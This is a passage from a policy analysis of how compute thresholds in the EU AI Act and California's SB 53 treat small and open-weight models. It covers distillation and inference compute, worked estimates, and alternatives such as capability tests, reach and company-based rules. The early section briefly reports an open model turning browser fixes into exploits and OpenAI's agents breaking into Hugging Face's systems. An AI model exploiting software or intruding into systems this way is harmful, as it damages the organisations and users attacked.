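An open model can now do the same kind of work. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported in *Open-weight models* that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 had turned fixes in six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, for about $1,000 per release. For these flaws, the head start that matters is the time between publishing a fix and installing it. That time is usually much shorter than the open model's lag behind the frontier, and finding more flaws in advance does not lengthen it.

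Defenders also differ in how fast they can act. Mozilla has skilled staff, early access to closed models and a way to update nearly all its users. A hospital may run old equipment that it can't easily update or switch off. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk, says a ransomware group can change its tactics within a week, but a hospital can't adapt that fast. A six-month lag may therefore give a browser maker enough time to respond but be far too short for a hospital.

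Supporters of open models reply that defenders need them too. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stop one attack can be used against millions more. Open models do benefit defenders, especially organisations without access to the most capable closed models. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using those closed models to find security flaws, so many defenders do not get the full head start.

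The length of the head start is also uncertain. AISI found that open models' lag in cyber skills had shrunk from 6–10 months to 4–7 months, but in October Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on its own cyber index. The two figures come from different tests, so they do not show that the lag has grown again. AISI declined to predict whether open models would soon match the large jumps in cyber skill it saw in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

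A developer can lengthen the head start by delaying the release of a model's parameters. Z.ai held back the parameters of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while security partners tested the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

A head start of a few months is much less useful against biological weapons. New vaccines, stockpiles of protective equipment and checks on orders for synthetic DNA take far longer to put in place than software fixes, which companies can send out within days.

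## What counts as training compute when a model learns from a larger one or reasons longer?

The EU AI Act counts the computation used to update a model's parameters and to generate private training data for it toward the threshold of 10^25 operations. It excludes the computation used to train a larger model that the model learned from, and the computation the model uses to answer questions after release. California's SB 53 names fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but not generated data. These rules matter for small models because better data and post-training are probably among the main reasons those models have improved.

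### How small models gain from other computation

Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. In one form, the student trains on soft labels, which are the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. The student can learn more from each token this way than from ordinary text, which shows only which token came next and not which alternatives were nearly as likely.

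The teacher can also generate text for the student to train on, called synthetic data, such as worked solutions to mathematical problems. Erben and colleagues cite research in which models with only 125 million parameters reached 63% on the mathematics test GSM8K after fine-tuning on such data. Earlier models had needed about 34 billion parameters to reach 80%. The gain is narrow, since small models still seem less flexible than larger ones when reasoning across subjects.

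In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the better kinds of answer more likely. Generating the attempts can take most of the computation. When DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero by having it play the board game Go against itself, generating each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, roughly 540 times as many as training on it. Language model developers have usually spent much less compute on post-training than on pre-training. Erben and colleagues estimate that training Llama 3.1 405B on example answers took about 1% as much compute as its pre-training, but DeepSeek spent about 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on post-training.

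A model can also use more inference compute by writing a longer chain of reasoning or by making several attempts and choosing among them. This improves the answer without changing the model's parameters.

### What the Commission includes

The European Commission (2025) counts training compute differently for two thresholds. For the 10^23 threshold, it counts only computation that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, a provider must calculate a wider, cumulative total, which as a general rule includes all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. Recital 111 of the Act lists pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples.

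The provider must count the forward passes that generated private synthetic data, including passes for discarded data. If a teacher model generates 100 samples and the provider trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts because the provider needed all of them to select those 10.

The student's provider must count the compute. The Commission makes no exception for data that another company's model generated, so a provider that pays for access to a closed teacher must include computation done in someone else's data centre. That computation is hard to estimate if the teacher's owner does not publish the model's number of active parameters. The provider must document its assumptions, which can greatly change the estimate. For example, assuming 200 billion active parameters when the true number is 400 billion would halve the estimated compute for generating the data.

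The compute used to generate public synthetic data does not count, because a developer that collects trillions of tokens from the web may be unable to tell which of them a model wrote. This reason is practical and unrelated to capability, since a student model learns the same from a text whether or not the text is public.

The provider can also leave out:

- the training of a teacher used in distillation
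- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers in reinforcement learning
- safety tests and other evaluations
- experiments that only taught the developer's staff something

The Commission gives no reason for excluding the teacher's training. Erben and colleagues discuss the underlying difficulty that nobody can reliably work out how much of the compute used on one model carries over to another through the data it produces. The exclusion for auxiliary models covers only their training. The general rule seems to count the compute used to run a reward model on the student's answers, because this helps improve the student.

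If a provider merges existing models or starts from existing weights, the compute used to produce those weights counts toward the new model's total. The teacher's training compute would therefore count for a student that starts as a cut-down copy of the teacher, but not for one trained from scratch on the teacher's outputs.

### A worked example

Suppose a company trains a dense model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Llama 3.1 405B wrote 1 trillion of these tokens, and the company has not published them. Generating text needs only the forward pass, so it takes about two operations per parameter per token instead of six. Ignoring the computation for reading prompts and handling long texts, the two amounts are:

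student's training = 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

data generation = 2 × (405 × 10^9) × 10^12 = 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP

Generating one-fifteenth of the data thus takes more computation than training the student on all of it.

| What the total includes | Total (FLOP) | Position against 10^25 | When the EU rules give this total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's training only | 7.2 × 10^23 | 14 times under | If the teacher's text is public |
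| Student's training and data generation, with all the text used | 1.5 × 10^24 | 6.5 times under | If the text is private |
| Student's training and data generation, with nine-tenths of the text discarded | 8.8 × 10^24 | 1.1 times under | If the text is private |
| Student's training, data generation with all the text used, and the teacher's training | 4.0 × 10^25 | 4 times over | Never, for a student trained from scratch |

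The student stays below the threshold in every case the Commission recognises, although its total compute varies by a factor of 12. That total also depends heavily on the choice of teacher. A sparse teacher with 37 billion active parameters, like DeepSeek-V3, would add only 7.4 × 10^22 operations if the company used all the text.

Soft labels could put the same student over the threshold. If Llama 3.1 405B supplied private soft labels for all 15 trillion tokens, running it would take 1.2 × 10^25 operations, bringing the total to about 1.3 × 10^25. This total can't be calculated from the student's parameter count and training tokens alone. The Commission doesn't mention soft labels, but its general rule appears to cover them. If it does, the 8-billion-parameter student would be presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and its provider would have to notify the Commission.

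Outside estimates of compute often rely on those two numbers, so the estimates can be lower than the legal total. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro is an estimated 3 × 10^23 operations short of the EU threshold. A teacher model with 37 billion active parameters would use that many operations to generate about 4 trillion private tokens, including discarded ones. It is unknown whether DeepSeek generated close to that many tokens.

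### Where the Joint Research Centre study differs

Erben and colleagues proposed a narrower rule for the Joint Research Centre. It would count operations that directly update the final model's parameters or create training inputs that depend on the model's current state. Self-play in AlphaGo Zero counts because each position is most useful to the version of the model that produced it. Generating text that any developer could reuse does not count, since such text is like an ordinary dataset. They acknowledge that this conflicts with recital 111, which lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

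In the worked example, their rule gives 7.2 × 10^23 if the teacher writes text, whether private or public. The rule does count the compute used to produce soft labels, so the total with soft labels is again about 1.3 × 10^25. It excludes the teacher's training as long as the teacher doesn't change. If the two models train together and learn from each other, it counts the training of both.

They also differ from the Commission in counting only the largest model when several are combined. For a sparse model made from ten models trained with 10^25 operations each, they would count 10^25 operations. The Commission's rule on reused weights suggests adding all ten, for a total of 10^26.

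A case study in the same report shows how little some effective techniques add under any rule. The research institute AllenAI improved its Tülu 405B model by training it to prefer the better of two answers. For each token, the training took six operations per parameter, and running an unchanged copy of the model for comparison took two more:

(6 + 2) × (150 × 10^6 tokens) × (405 × 10^9 parameters) ≈ 5 × 10^20 FLOP

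That is about 1/80,000 of the original training compute, yet the model's average test score rose from 58.2 to 61.2. Erben and colleagues would let providers skip detailed tracking of operations that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks for it. They concede that techniques that use this little compute can still improve capabilities that matter for systemic risk. No accounting rule can fix that, because the techniques add so little to the total.

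### When a company distils its own model

The rule is less clear when the teacher and the student belong to the same company. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, says that the original model's compute counts too, so a smaller variant is still a general-purpose model if the larger one was. This is a natural reading for quantisation, which stores the same parameters with less precision, but for distillation it seems to conflict with the Commission's exclusion of the teacher's training compute.

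The confusion probably comes from the Commission's broad definition of a model, which includes everything a provider does after the large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. The Commission also mentions distillation as one of the techniques that make a model's boundaries hard to draw. If the student is only a later stage of the teacher, it belongs in the systemic-risk category whenever the teacher does, regardless of the student's own training compute.

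Whether a student counts as a new model should probably depend on how the company made it. A student trained from scratch has its own large pre-training run, and the Commission says a model's lifecycle begins with that run, so the student should count as a new model. A student that starts from the teacher's weights looks more like further development of the teacher. The Commission has not given an example of either case, and the answer affects any small model that a frontier developer distils from its flagship.

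### How SB 53's wording compares

Unlike recital 111, SB 53 lists reinforcement learning among the later training that counts, but this makes no practical difference because the Commission counts all parameter updates. The main difference is that a regulator would have less support in SB 53's list than in the EU recital for arguing that generating data is part of the computing for a training run.

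| Computation | EU total for the 10^25 threshold | Erben and colleagues' proposal | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning updates | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Running a teacher to write private text | Yes, including discarded text | No, if others could reuse it | Not mentioned |
| Running a teacher to supply private soft labels | Probably, under the general rule | Yes | Not mentioned |
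| Generating public synthetic data | No | No, if others could reuse it | Not mentioned |
| Training the teacher | No | No, if the teacher stays unchanged | Not mentioned |
| Answering users after release | No | No | No |

For small models, the gap in SB 53 currently has little effect. Even if California counted everything in the worked example, including the teacher's training, the total of 4.0 × 10^25 would be well below 10^26. Through data generation alone, the student would cross the state threshold only if Llama 3.1 405B generated more than 120 trillion tokens. New York's repealed clause on distilled models instead used both the cost of the distillation and the teacher's status.

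Generated data also matters less when another company modifies a model. Under the EU's one-third rule, a company that modifies a model outside the systemic-risk category counts only the compute used to update parameters, so generating data for fine-tuning does not bring the company closer to becoming a provider. SB 53 probably exempts companies that only fine-tune.

### Ord's argument about inference compute

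Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that training thresholds may stop working if developers improve models mainly through inference compute. Ord, a researcher at Oxford, starts from earlier findings that ten times as much inference compute often improves performance as much as three to ten times as much pre-training compute. He turns this into a rule of thumb, in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

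effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

In his example, a model trained with 10^24 operations uses 10,000 times the normal inference compute and performs like a model trained with 10^27. The formula gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, or about 6 × 10^26, so he rounded up slightly. Either way, a model far below the EU threshold would match one above the threshold in the US state laws.

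The formula implies that Llama 3.1 8B would need about 43 times its normal inference compute to match a model trained with 10^25 operations, and about 1,150 times to match one trained with 10^26. Both multiples are very sensitive to the exchange rate. Across the range of rates Ord cites, the second runs from about 140 to 19,000.

Ord warned against relying too heavily on such formulas. Many techniques reach a plateau beyond which extra inference compute achieves nothing, and getting past it takes substantial research. A GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the usual compute might waste most of it. But Ord also thought these limits were rising quickly, since OpenAI had shown its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model.

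Extra inference compute helps most with tasks where someone can check the answer objectively, as in some mathematics and programming, and with problems that take people a long time to think through. It should therefore help more with finding flaws in software than with recalling obscure facts, which small models are bad at.

Whoever runs the model pays for the extra computation every time. Ord concludes that open-weight models which need a lot of inference would be less useful to their users, and also less dangerous if they spread. This is reassuring about large-scale use, but less so about a few important tasks. A 1,000-token answer from Llama 3.1 8B takes about 1.6 × 10^13 operations. With 1,150 times as much computation, it would take 1.8 × 10^16, or under 40 seconds on one H100 at 50% utilisation. Text generation usually achieves lower utilisation, but the cost would still be small for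 someone who needs only a handful of answers.

Counting inference toward a threshold would be difficult because the total would then depend on how people use a model as well as on the model itself. As a possible solution, Ord suggests a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from a lot of inference compute. He admits that this would be more complicated and leave fewer clear lines.

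Developers can also use inference compute during training, which Ord treats as a separate case. A model that reasons at length can write better training data, and its successor can learn to give the same answers with less reasoning. AlphaGo Zero improved by repeating this cycle, and Ord thinks it might produce very rapid gains in other fields. In this case, the EU total does include the extra computation if the data is private. If the teacher in the worked example wrote 20 tokens of reasoning and drafts for each token the company kept, generating the data would take 1.6 × 10^25 operations, enough to put the student over the EU threshold by itself.

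### No duties attached to inference

*Beyond Training*, a September 2026 preprint by Samar Ansari of the University of Chester, surveys the EU AI Act, the revoked Executive Order 14110 and the UK's non-statutory code of practice for frontier AI. None of these rules imposes a duty based on how much inference compute a model uses. The survey does not include the laws in California, New York and Illinois, but their thresholds also depend on training compute.

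The EU rules come closest to taking inference into account. They count the forward passes that generate private data. The European Commission also strongly advises a provider that contests its model's classification to describe the model's expected tool use and context length (how much text the model can handle at once), both of which affect what the model can do when it runs. But only a provider already above the threshold has any reason to submit this information.

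Duties tied to inference would also be hard to apply to small open models. A cloud company can measure how much computing a customer uses, though *Beyond Training* notes that monitoring individual queries intrudes on users' privacy more than monitoring training runs. When people run a downloaded model on their own computers, no company can measure that use. Ansari therefore treats local use as a limit on what the mechanisms he rates can cover.

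## Would a different kind of threshold cover risky small models?

Two of the proposed alternatives, a much lower compute threshold and mandatory tests for dangerous skills, could cover a dangerous small model regardless of who developed it. Either would also create work for the developers of hundreds of mostly harmless models. In the EU, most of the political pressure is to cover fewer models, because governments and researchers complain that a fixed threshold covers too many.

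### How many models will cross the fixed thresholds

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 165 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028 (median estimate, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306).

They start from the total compute available for AI, which they assume will grow about 4.1-fold a year. For 2025 and 2026, they assign 40% of it to training released models, and for the two years after that, 30%. The rest goes to experiments, answering users and other work. They then divide the training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as developers did from 2017 to 2023.

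In 2023, for example, the models in Epoch AI's database used about 1.35 × 10^26 operations in total. About 90% of that went to models within a factor of ten of the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra. That 90% was enough compute for two models of Gemini Ultra's size or 24 models a tenth as large, and the range actually contained 11 models. For future years, Kumar and Manning draw models of random size from each size band until they have used up its compute, and they run the whole simulation 1,000 times.

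| End of year | Models above 10^25: median (90% interval) | Models above 10^26: median (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Kumar and Manning checked the method against the real counts for 2020 to 2023, all of which fell within its 90% intervals. But they had fitted the method to data that included those years, which weakens the check. The database also leaves out models that are not widely used, heavily cited, expensive or otherwise notable, so the medians are probably too low. However, the number of models subject to duties under the AI Act could be smaller than the forecast, since developers release some models only outside the EU.

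Epoch AI has identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 operations, and another 22 that might have been. It counts a model and its later variants as one. The newest models on its list date from about mid-2025, so the total at the end of 2026 is almost certainly higher. The count of 33 is already within the forecast interval for the end of 2025.

A second forecast gives similar results for the threshold in the US state laws. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (plausible range 10 to 80) and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The two forecasts use the same database, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

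### The dispute over 10^25

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Epoch AI estimates that two models from the French company Mistral used 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25 operations, above the present threshold but far below 10^26, which might explain France's interest.

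Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported revising the threshold and adding a rebuttal mechanism. The Act already lets the provider of a model above the threshold argue that its model is an exception, so a new mechanism would presumably make that argument easier to win. If it only removed models from the systemic-risk category, it would not cover a dangerous model below the threshold.

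The Commission can change the number through a delegated act, which can adjust details of an EU law without a full legislative procedure. In July 2025 it planned to brief member states on an update that September, and preferred to keep this separate from its wider simplification of digital rules. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission had still not committed to an update by April 2026, although he expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months. The amendments of July 2026 left the number unchanged.

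Researchers at two think tanks have also asked for a review. Bertin Martens of Bruegel, quoted in udn's *歐盟AI法規面臨競爭與企業出走壓力 智庫籲重審標準* in September 2026, expected hundreds of models to pass 10^25 in the next few years and did not see how the AI Office would supervise them. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, doubt that training compute is sufficient, or even necessary, for judging a model's risk, and expect it to become a worse guide as distillation and small specialised models improve. Amazon and Microsoft were among their project's supporters. Raising the threshold could meet Martens' complaint but not the one in the paper, because it would exempt more of the models the paper describes.

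### Two test cases

To compare the alternatives, suppose a developer releases a new open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, trained with 7.2 × 10^23 operations, the same as Llama 3.1 8B. Its scores on general tests are unremarkable, but it can substantially help a novice make a biological weapon. The developer could be a large company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and has already trained frontier models, or a startup that has trained nothing else. Under the current EU and state laws, neither would have to test the model for this skill.

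| Kind of threshold | Covers the large company's model? | Covers the startup's model? |
|---|---|---|
| Higher compute threshold | No | No |
| Compute threshold below 7.2 × 10^23 | Yes | Yes |
| A tenth of the largest training run | No | No |
| Score for general capability | No | No |
| Tests for dangerous skills | Yes, if someone runs them | Yes, if someone runs them |
| Reach | Only once many people use it | Only once many people use it |
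| Company's research spending | Yes, if the duties extend to all its models | No |
| Separate threshold for biology | Only if trained mainly on biological data | Only if trained mainly on biological data |

### Raising or lowering the number

A higher threshold would let the AI Office concentrate on fewer models. By Kumar and Manning's median estimates, a threshold of 10^26 would have cut the number of models above it at the end of 2026 from 77 to 24. But they expect 81 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028, so the EU would have to raise the threshold again after about two years.

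Both test cases would stay exempt, and so would much larger open models such as Llama 3.1 405B and probably Kimi K3.

A threshold below 7.2 × 10^23 would cover both test cases. It would be as easy to apply as the current threshold, and regulators would not have to guess in advance which small models are dangerous. But the governments asking for a change want a higher threshold, and Erben and colleagues would lower the current one only as a last resort.

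The main drawback of a lower threshold is that it would include many harmless models. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10^23 operations, about ten times as many as it has listed above 10^25. Fewer than half of the 324 were notable enough for the database behind the forecasts. Applying full systemic-risk duties to all of them would be expensive for small developers, and the AI Office could not check most of the results because it has only a few dozen evaluators.

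Lighter duties would reduce this burden. Kumar and Manning suggest making requirements more proportionate for less risky models and increasing the regulator's capacity. A law could, for instance, require a single set of tests before release for models above a lower threshold, and require audits and safety frameworks only for the largest models.

The lower number would also soon be too high. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, then after two years a developer could reproduce the test model with 8 × 10^22 operations, which is below even the Commission's threshold for counting a model as general-purpose.

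### Tying the threshold to the largest training run

A relative threshold moves with the frontier. In Kumar and Manning's example, a regulator would identify the largest existing model and, for the next three months, apply extra duties to any new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute. Their median forecast is that this would cover 14 to 16 new models each year from 2025 to 2028. The 90% intervals for the yearly counts are wide, ranging from 6 to 35 models across the period, but they grow much more slowly than those for a fixed threshold.

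The relative figures are lower than 165 partly because they include only one year's releases, while the 165 includes every model since 2023. The difference between the medians for 2027 and 2028 suggests about 48 new models above 10^25 in 2028. A relative threshold would therefore cut that year's new cases by about two-thirds, which would still help a small regulator.

A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run would give developers less certainty than a fixed one. If the largest run used 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 10^25. If another company then trained a model with 5 × 10^26, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10^25, and developers of models between the two thresholds would lose their extra duties even though their models hadn't changed. Unlike with a fixed threshold, the regulator would also need to know how much compute the largest run used, which developers often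 keep secret.

Kumar and Manning point out that the choice between an absolute and a relative threshold depends on whether a model's danger comes from its absolute compute or from its position relative to the frontier. A relative threshold suits the purpose Erben and colleagues defend, which is to cover only frontier models, and it is not meant to cover the two test cases. If xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 operations, as Epoch AI speculates, the test model used about one seven-hundredth as much.

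### Testing what a model can do

A capability threshold looks at test results instead of compute. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, developed one for the AI Act, which places a model in the systemic-risk category if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Their study is part of the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, whose summary describes the method. It takes results from a varied set of existing benchmarks and combines them by principal components analysis, a statistical technique that finds the weighted sums of scores that best account for the differences between models. In the simplest case, with a single sum:

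capability = w1 × score1 + w2 × score2 + ... + wn × scoren

The weights come from the data, so nobody has to decide how much mathematics should count relative to programming. The approach would correct one failure of the compute threshold, because a small model that rivaled the leading models would get a high score whatever its training compute.

A threshold based on general benchmarks would still miss both test cases, because it is designed to measure general capability. Suppose the law used ten equally weighted benchmarks, and the test model was average on nine of them and three standard deviations above average on the tenth. Its mean score would be only 0.3 standard deviations above average. A general set of benchmarks might also contain no questions about biological weapons.

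Tests for particular dangers would work better. A law could require developers to measure how much a model helps a novice with specific steps in making a weapon, and impose further duties above a set score. The same threshold would apply to large companies and startups.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) raises several objections to making a law's coverage depend on such results. Researchers disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. Some dangers may arise during training, when the model's abilities are hardest to assess. Developers would also have a reason not to look for dangerous skills, because finding one would bring them under the law. Ball and Ramakrishnan still think it might be reasonable, with caution, to regulate any developer whose model clearly shows highly dangerous capabilities.

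A law can remove the incentive not to test by requiring the test from every developer above some low compute threshold, but that brings back the burden on developers of harmless models. Computing power would be a small part of the cost. A careful developer would fine-tune the model before release to see what an attacker could get out of it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter model on 1 billion tokens would cost about $50 at Heim and Koessler's rental price and 50% utilisation. The biologists, the secure handling of dangerous material and the design of a reliable test would cost far more. A government institute could pay these costs once and offer the same test to every developer, which would help the startup most.

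Fine-tuned models need a separate answer because someone could add a dangerous skill to a harmless model after its release. The Joint Research Centre lists another study in the collection that proposes using changes in a modified model's behaviour to decide whether it counts as new. In principle, this test could catch a dangerous modification that uses too little compute to meet the Commission's one-third threshold. However, someone would still have to compare the model's behaviour before and after the modification, and a person who fine-tunes a model to cause harm will not volunteer to do so.

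### Counting the people who use a model

Reach is the number of people who use a model, as CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* explains. The argument for using reach is that some harms grow with the number of users, even if the model is not especially capable. The Joint Research Centre's *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* gives biased answers as an example. A slight bias does little harm in a model that a few hundred people use, but it could affect millions if the model screens job applicants across Europe. The study proposes a way to measure reach that the Commission could use to decide which models pose systemic risks.

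A threshold based on the number of users would cover popular small models that every compute threshold misses. But the number of users is a poor measure of the danger in the test cases, where a single user could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Neither developer would have any duty at release, when the model has no users. The large company's model might cross the threshold sooner because the company is better known, which has nothing to do with how dangerous the model is.

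Use of open models is also harder to measure, because their users do not register with the developer. A law could require repositories and cloud companies to report what they know, but their reports would still miss private copies, including those held by people with the most reason to hide their use.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, want the legal threshold to apply to companies instead of models. Their illustrative text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They are open to a different figure, or to measuring spending on compute instead.

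One reason to regulate companies rather than individual models is that companies change more slowly. It is easier for a regulator to identify the few firms spending billions than to settle what counts as training compute. That question may get harder if, for example, models keep learning while people use them, because regulators would then have to decide whether all the compute that runs them counts as training. Similarly, banks and insurers are often regulated as companies because their products change quickly and a failure in one part of the business can make a safe product risky.

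Some dangers also come from combining models. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a company that has a powerful autonomous model without dangerous biological knowledge and a much weaker model with it. Either might be manageable alone, but together they could be dangerous. Regulating only the powerful model would not address this danger, and neither would assessing each model separately.

This approach is clearly better than California's SB 53 at covering the large company's 8-billion-parameter test model, because SB 53 limits nearly all of a large developer's duties to frontier models. Under one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's suggestions, a covered company would regularly disclose whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it was training, storing or deploying, and how it had looked for them. The test model would be included. For an open model, the law would also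 have to require this disclosure before release, because a regular report might come afterwards. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest additional disclosure for major decisions that could substantially increase the risk of severe harm, and publishing the test model should qualify.

The startup would be exempt by design. Ball and Ramakrishnan want to spare small companies the cost, avoid pushing the market towards a few large firms and save the government's limited expertise for frontier AI. They are less worried about large companies splitting their spending among subsidiaries, because courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one.

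They accept that their approach could fail if dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier. They write that they "do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate such models. If only a manageable number of firms were developing them, a second company-based law could cover those firms. Otherwise, governments might consider strict limits on possessing or using powerful models, but those limits would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They most firmly endorse investing heavily in making critical infrastructure more resilient, which would help against both test models without anyone having to identify either developer.

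A later American idea has the same gap. According to Lawfare, the executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would legally bind all frontier developers, subject to a government supervisor and the courts. A startup behind the frontier would not be a member.

### Separate thresholds for dangerous fields

A law can set a lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on one kind of data, as Executive Order 14110 did for biology. The lower threshold applies equally to startups and large companies, and does not affect most ordinary chatbots.

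It would not cover the test model if the model had learned biology from general text. Lawmakers could widen the rule to any model whose training data included certain pathogen sequences or laboratory protocols, whatever their share of the total. Developers would then have to search trillions of tokens for such material, and lawmakers would have to describe it without publishing a guide to what is dangerous.

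The method suits biology better than hacking. Few people need a model trained on the genomes of human viruses, but many need one trained on computer code, and the skills that help a programmer fix a flaw also help an attacker exploit it. A low threshold for code would therefore cover a large share of harmless programming assistants. For cyberattacks, testing what a model can do seems more useful than a rule about its training data.

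### Why timing matters more for open weights

The developer of a closed service can add a filter, restrict access or withdraw the model after discovering a dangerous skill. None of this works on copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. A threshold that applies only after release can still lead to warnings and prevent further versions, but it cannot reverse the original release.

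Compute and company thresholds can apply before training starts. Tests for dangerous skills can apply between training and release, while the parameters can still be kept private. Thresholds based on reach apply after release almost by definition. The Commission can also designate a model, but for open models below the threshold it would probably do so only after release, since their developers have no duty to announce them.

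Testing before release cannot find everything. EU lawmakers accept in recital 111 of the AI Act that people may understand a model's full capabilities better once it is on the market or companies start using it. This is a reason to keep monitoring any model after release, and to leave a margin for error if the model is open, because other people will already have copies by the time anyone discovers what the tests missed.

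Information gathered after a model's release would still be useful. Meyers and colleagues point out that the Act does not require providers of general-purpose models without systemic risk to monitor them on the market, or to exchange information about serious incidents with the companies that build on them. A hospital supplier could discover a dangerous flaw in a small open model and have no duty to tell its developer. Meyers and colleagues propose a shared system for reporting incidents, and suggest that platforms that host many models could be pivotal in monitoring risks. A platform can stop offering a dangerous model and warn people who have downloaded it. This would slow the model's spread but would not stop anyone who already had a copy from using it.

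### The case for leaving small models exempt

One argument for the exemption is that it helps research. A university group can download a small model, examine its parameters, change them and repeat another group's experiment, usually on hardware it already owns. AISI and CAISI could test GLM-5.2 without Z.ai's cooperation because the parameters were public. If each release required a legal review, some academic groups would probably stop publishing models, and safety researchers would have fewer to study.

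Compliance also affects competition, because large companies can spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over billions in revenue, while a startup may have one person to do the paperwork. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite the researcher Jeffrey Ding's argument that the economic benefits of a new technology often come more from its widespread use than from the invention itself. They use this argument against rules on how people use AI, but it also applies to small open models, which help spread the technology because a business can adapt one without asking the developer or paying for each query.

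Supporters also argue that openness improves security, because more people can find flaws in a public model and defenders can run it on their own machines without sending sensitive data to another company. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 during the July 2026 attack is an example, although that model is not small. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the most advanced models to be especially useful for defence, so small open models may matter most to organisations that can't get access to the advanced ones.

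Finally, a duty in one country may do little if developers elsewhere release equivalent models. An American startup might withhold the test model after it fails a test, and a foreign developer might publish a similar one a month later. This objection applies to most rules about software, and it is weaker in a market as large as the EU, where developers must comply or lose customers. But an attacker can still download a foreign model whose developer
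 has given up those customers.

These are good arguments against applying audits, safety frameworks and registration to every small model. They are less convincing against a short test for a few skills that could help cause a catastrophe, particularly if a public institute supplies the test. Researchers and startups would lose little if their models passed, as most presumably would. The case for requiring the test then depends on how often it would find a dangerous model, how many dangerous models it would miss, and whether a developer whose model failed would have to keep the parameters private.
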